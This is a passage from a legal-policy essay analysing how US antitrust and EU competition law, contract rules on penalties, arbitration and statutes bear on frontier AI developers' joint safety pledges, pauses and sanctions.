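The choice of test matters a great deal because the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general, customers and competitors can all sue, and a private plaintiff who wins collects three times the loss. If a pledge delayed better models by a month and 50 million subscribers each lost $2 of value, they could claim $300 million for a loss of $100 million. Any one member might have to pay the whole sum, with no right to make the others share it.

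### Restricting output

Courts usually treat an agreement among competitors to produce or sell less as illegal per se. A sanction pledge could look like such an agreement because members would promise not to release models that haven't passed certain tests, and the penalty for a lapse might be a joint pause or a temporary ban on new releases.

Developers would answer that they were protecting the public, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics stopped engineers from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead clients to choose cheap, careless work, which might make buildings dangerous. The Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good for the public,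 so defendants could not argue that competition in their own industry was too dangerous.

A pledge would be narrower than the engineers' ban, because developers would still compete on price and on most features of their models. They could also argue that common safety tests help competition, since customers can't easily judge a model's safety themselves. The Court was open to a similar argument in 1999, when it refused to condemn a dental association's limits on advertising without looking more closely at whether they protected patients from misleading claims. Arguing that common tests help competition is probably a better defence than saying that rivalry itself might cause a catastrophe.

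### Boycotting a competitor

A sanction pledge also exposes members to the charge that they acted together to harm a rival. The leading case is *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). A purchasing cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops expelled one of them, Pacific, without notice or a hearing. Pacific lost its share of the cooperative's profits but could still buy supplies there. The Supreme Court declined to treat the expulsion as illegal per se unless Pacific first showed that the cooperative had market power, or sole control of something shops needed to compete.

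Frontier developers would fail that test more easily than a group of stationers, because a few of them dominate their market and some supply the computing power that others need. The penalties most likely to deter a lapse are therefore also the most likely to be illegal. Expelling a member from a research group would be fairly safe legally, but jointly cutting off its computing power would not.

A safety standard wouldn't necessarily protect AI developers from antitrust liability. In 1961 the Supreme Court considered a complaint from the maker of a gas burner that had failed an industry association's safety tests. The maker alleged that the tests were arbitrary and influenced by its competitors, and that gas companies in the association had refused to supply gas for the burner, which made it almost impossible to sell. The Court held that such a boycott would be illegal per se.

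Setting up a tribunal would not solve the problem by itself either. In the 1930s, American dress designers agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies of their work. Their guild investigated shops, held hearings and fined members that broke the agreement, much as a body enforcing a sanction pledge would. The Supreme Court ruled against the guild in 1941, partly because it had set up its own tribunals to punish violations outside the legal system.

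Competitors have also used safety rulings against one another. In the 1970s an executive at a company that made boiler safety devices helped arrange an official-looking letter from an engineering society suggesting that a rival's device was unsafe. The company's sales staff showed the letter to customers. In 1982 the US Supreme Court held the society liable, although the society had not approved the scheme. An independent body that ruled on AI lapses would need to keep members' employees out of its decisions, or liability for a false finding could bankrupt it.

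The threat of a lawsuit also weakens deterrence. In an earlier example, a cloud company would lose $1 billion by cutting off an offender, and would value the deterrent effect at $200 million. Suppose it also faces a 20 per cent chance that the offender sues and wins $3 billion. That adds $600 million to the expected cost of cutting the offender off, so the company will keep its promise only if breaking it would cost more than $1.4 billion, and a $900 million deposit is no longer enough.

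### Why a strong pledge is easier to attack

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) applies antitrust law to the four versions of coordinated pausing described earlier. A developer that pauses on its own, even under public pressure, runs little antitrust risk because it has made no agreement. A formal pausing agreement could be illegal per se, because competitors would be promising to limit what they develop and sell.

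A shared auditor is an intermediate case, because each developer would sign a contract only with the auditor. An independent auditor with objective tests would give the companies a better argument for being judged under the rule of reason, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. A court could also find an agreement among the developers despite their separate contracts. In 1939 the Supreme Court found that film distributors had conspired even though each had dealt separately with the same cinema operator, because each knew that the others had received the same proposal. A pause required by statute would not violate antitrust law.

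OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a careful rival raises the same issue. OpenAI could stop competing unilaterally, but Felstead points out that it also promises to assist the rival, which presumably has to consent. Once the two companies worked out the terms, they could have an agreement to restrict output.

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, identifies the central difficulty. A pause works better if developers commit to it, notify one another, verify compliance and set consequences for cheating, but each of these features helps to prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. A sanction pledge needs all four, so a plaintiff could use the signed pledge itself as evidence of the agreement.

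An antitrust case requires more than proof of an agreement. Companies routinely sign joint ventures in the open, and a court applying the rule of reason would still ask whether the pledge did more harm than good to competition. The legal risk is greatest for terms that a court might condemn per se, without weighing those effects. Developers could reduce that risk by leaving out joint pauses and boycotts and relying on deposits.

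#### What each company can do alone

A company can usually choose its own customers. In 1919 the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer without a monopoly could announce in advance when it would refuse to sell, and then refuse. Google could announce that it would stop supplying computing power to any developer that released a model without a particular test, and it could write this condition into its cloud contracts. Courts normally judge such terms between a supplier and a customer by the rule of reason, although they would scrutinize Google more closely because it competes with some of the developers it supplies.

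Several suppliers could adopt similar rules, but each would have to decide independently. If they first met to agree on the wording, a court might find a conspiracy. Independent rules would also give the members less assurance than a pledge, since any supplier could drop its rule before it had to act.

Antitrust law is also more lenient toward release clauses than toward joint penalties. A developer that uses a release clause to relax its own safeguards after a rival's lapse acts alone and puts more product on the market. If it joins the others in penalising the rival, it risks an antitrust suit. The law therefore discourages the response that would protect the public and permits the one that adds danger.

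### The law applied to each pledge

A pledge contains many separate promises, some much riskier than others. The table shows how American courts would probably treat the main ones.

| What members agree to do | Pledge | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Share traces of an intruder | Defence | Lawful, and possibly exempt |
| Refuse to deal with a company that sells a stolen model | Defence | Possibly an illegal boycott |
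| Forfeit a deposit after a lapse | Sanction | Uncertain, with a fair case for the rule of reason |
| Cut off an offender's computing power together | Sanction | Serious risk of being illegal per se |
| Pause together | Sanction | Serious risk of being illegal per se |
| Lend staff and computers in an emergency | Aid | Probably lawful |
| Charge an agreed price to an offender's customers | Aid | Serious risk of being illegal per se |

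The defence pledge has the clearest legal protection. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about a cyber threat or help one another prevent, investigate or limit one. That exemption would cover much of what members could do after somebody stole a model. But Congress let the act lapse for six weeks in autumn 2025 before reviving it temporarily, so members shouldn't rely on it alone. They should also leave the thief's products to the courts, because a joint refusal to deal would look a lot like the dress designers' boycott.

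The same exemption could cover part of an aid pledge. A model that breaks into other companies' computers is a cyber threat, so the exemption would probably let rivals help contain it, but it might not cover a model that gives somebody instructions for a biological weapon. Even without an exemption, helping a company through an emergency would be fairly easy to defend, as long as members did not share their prices or release plans.

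If rivals promised to serve an offender's customers at cost during a shutdown, their agreement on price would create a legal problem. The Supreme Court has treated agreements among competitors on maximum prices as illegal per se, even when they help customers. It would be safer for the offender to rent spare capacity from each rival under a separate contract and keep serving its own customers.

A sanction pledge has no comparable protection. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, courts judge qualifying research ventures by the rule of reason, and ventures that notify the government in advance can limit damages to the actual loss. Developers could probably use the act to design and run safety tests together. But Felstead notes that it excludes agreements that restrict what members sell, so it would protect the testing but not the penalty. Forfeiting a deposit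 doesn't directly stop anyone from selling a model, but a plaintiff could still argue that the pledge delayed releases by making it expensive to skip a test.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

Developers have already been sued over much less than a pledge. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down AI development and that this would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

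They argue that the agreement largely took shape on 12 September, when Amodei published the essay calling for a slower pace and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly supported it. They don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues that private agreements among for-profit companies themselves endanger safety.

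The court does not appear to have ruled yet. The subscribers who sued may struggle to show an agreement, because endorsing an essay commits nobody to a date, a limit or a penalty. In 2007 the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough. The subscribers must also show that they lost something. A signed pledge would show an agreement and, if it delayed a model, might help them show a loss. Even a weak case can discourage cooperation, because companies must consider years of litigation as well as the chance of losing.

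### The argument over a waiver

In the same essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between developers, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not believe it needed an exemption or a new law to start. The two positions are compatible, because developers can probably compare test methods and incidents now. An agreement on how fast to develop AI is legally far riskier, and a waiver limited to conversations would not cover penalties.

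*AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a bill, backed by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff in July, that would create a narrow antitrust exemption for AI developers that share information about threats. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in this year's defence bill. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) also supports legislation to protect joint work on AI security risks.

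The wording of an exemption would decide which pledges benefit. Felstead quotes a Law Reform Institute draft that would exempt the exchange of "information or assistance relating to a frontier model risk". This would suit a defence or aid pledge well, but a court would have to read "assistance" very broadly for it to cover cutting off a rival's computing power.

Many officials and critics oppose an antitrust exemption. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that want both more regulation and permission to limit development together (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration later dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).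 Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

Zephyr Teachout makes a fuller case in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026). Teachout argues that companies don't need to collude to share safety information, that a cartel could escape the lawsuits that make companies careful, and that the threat of liability should stop investors from funding very dangerous products. The first point is right, and an exemption for joint penalties could easily be abused. But investors have kept funding frontier developers through years of warnings about catastrophe, and a company can't pay damages larger than it is worth.

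For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow down needs special protection. Most rejected a formal exemption but welcomed government guidance. One thought the *Professional Engineers* ruling arguably prevents courts from weighing safety against competition.

The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests reissuing them with a safe harbour for AI safety research, and the agencies have since opened a public inquiry into new guidelines. For guidance on a specific pledge, developers could submit a draft to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. The department can say that it has no present intention to sue, say that it would, or decline to answer. Even a favourable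 reply wouldn't bind a later administration, the states or private plaintiffs.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the president approve voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims for actions they take under those agreements. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. Section 708 could in principle cover a mutual-assistance pledge among AI developers, but only if the administration wanted one.

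### European competition law

Developers that sell in the European Union must also obey Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development". The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue.

In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete in cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the others. The case shows that the Commission will punish an agreement about research even if nobody has fixed a price. However, AI developers would be delaying a dangerous technology rather than suppressing a safer one, as the carmakers did.

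Article 101 allows agreements that improve products or promote technical progress, share the benefits fairly with consumers, restrict no more than necessary and leave enough competition. A common testing standard might qualify. A joint boycott by most of the leading developers would have trouble meeting the last two conditions.

### Making the promise enforceable

Even a lawful pledge binds its members only if somebody can enforce it. Enforcement also depends on legality, because courts generally refuse to enforce illegal agreements, and an agreement that violates Article 101 is automatically void. An offender would therefore have a strong reason to challenge the pledge under antitrust law, since winning could save its deposit.

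#### Deposits and the rule against penalties

Contracts often set in advance how much a party must pay if it breaks its promise. American courts enforce such terms if the sum is a reasonable estimate of a loss that would be hard to prove, but not if it is a penalty meant to frighten a party into performing. The same rule applies if the parties call the money a deposit.

This is awkward for a pledge meant to deter. In the earlier example, members that relied on deposits alone would each need to hand over more than $5 billion. If a lapse cost the other members $200 million in extra checks and lost business, a court would probably refuse to award them 25 times that amount. Most of the danger falls on the public, and the public's losses don't count as the members' own.

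English law is more flexible. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge on a driver who overstayed in a free car park, although the overstay caused the operator no direct loss. The operator had a legitimate interest in keeping spaces available, and the charge was not out of all proportion to that interest. Developers could choose English law for their contract and argue that they have a legitimate interest in preventing a disaster that would hurt the whole industry, but they would still have to justify a sum in the billions.

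Developers could instead form an association whose rules allow it to fine members. Courts often respect an association's discipline if it follows its own rules and treats the member fairly, but a member could still challenge an enormous fine. Alternatively, the association could charge everyone high dues and refund most of the money to members that pass their audits. A court might see a lost refund as the price of failing an audit rather than a penalty, although it would look at how the arrangement worked in practice.

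#### Arbitration

Members could send disputes to arbitration, where private judges decide instead of a court. They could choose judges who understand AI, keep confidential evidence out of public hearings and set a deadline of a few weeks. American courts seldom overturn arbitrators' decisions, and more than 170 countries have joined a convention on enforcing those made in other countries.

Arbitrators can't exempt the pledge from antitrust law. Their ruling wouldn't bind subscribers or regulators who never agreed to arbitration, and a court can refuse to enforce an award that violates competition law. A member could also delay payment by going to court, which is a good reason for an independent body to hold the money from the start.

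#### Who could sue

Normally only the parties to a contract, and outsiders they clearly meant to benefit, can enforce it. If Google promised to penalise Anthropic and then failed to do so, OpenAI could sue Google, but it might hope that another member would bear the cost of suing. The independent body should therefore sign the contract too, with its own right to collect deposits and fines.

A member suing to enforce the pledge would find it easier to win damages than an order making another member act. Courts order a party to do what it promised only when damages would be inadequate, and a judge may hesitate to make a company cut off a customer. A contract that specifies exactly what each member owes for failing to act would be easier to enforce than one that depends on such an order.

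The members could also give victims a right to sue. Under such a term, Hugging Face could have claimed compensation if OpenAI had broken a promise to stop its test. Victims have more reason than competitors to sue, but developers would be reluctant to expose themselves to lawsuits from every company their models might harm.

A public promise can have legal force without a contract. The FTC can act against a company that deceives consumers, which may include advertising a safeguard that the company doesn't use. If each developer independently decided to publish the same safeguards, the FTC could enforce those promises even if the developers had made no agreement with one another. But enforcement would depend on an agency whose priorities change and which has little power to fine a first offence of this kind.

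### A duty imposed by statute

A law requiring the safeguards would avoid most of these problems. If Congress ordered every developer to stop work at the same threshold, a company that obeyed would not be conspiring with its rivals. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. Developers can also campaign together for such a law, because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that competitors generally don't violate the Sherman Act by jointly lobbying for legislation.

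| | Private contract | Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Developers that sign | Every developer within the government's reach |
| Who enforces it? | The members or a body they appoint | A public agency or an attorney general |
| How large can a penalty be? | In American courts, a reasonable estimate of the members' loss | Whatever lawmakers set, within constitutional limits |
| Is there an antitrust risk? | Yes, especially for joint penalties | Very little for conduct that the law requires |
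| How fast can the rules change? | As fast as the members agree | Often slowly |

A statute could also authorise a private body to discipline developers, as American law does for stockbrokers, but that body would still have to act fairly. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange for ordering its members to cut their phone lines to a securities dealer without giving the dealer a reason or a hearing. The exchange's authority to regulate its members under securities law did not excuse the unfair procedure.

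Congress is considering several AI proposals. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also require audits of the leading developers twice a year, but House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In September, Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Hawley therefore supports some AI regulation, even though he opposes an exemption.

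Statutes can be vague too. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. But LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says the scope of this duty is unclear, which may partly explain why OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software.

Lawmakers also have to set a large enough penalty. A 2025 California law requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which makes many of their own promises legally binding. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That fine would do little to deter a developer that expected to gain $2 billion by skipping a test, even if it were certain to pay. Lawmakers could require each developer to deposit a much larger sum with a public agency, which would keep the money if a court confirmed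 a violation. Competitors would then not need to agree on the penalty or impose it themselves.
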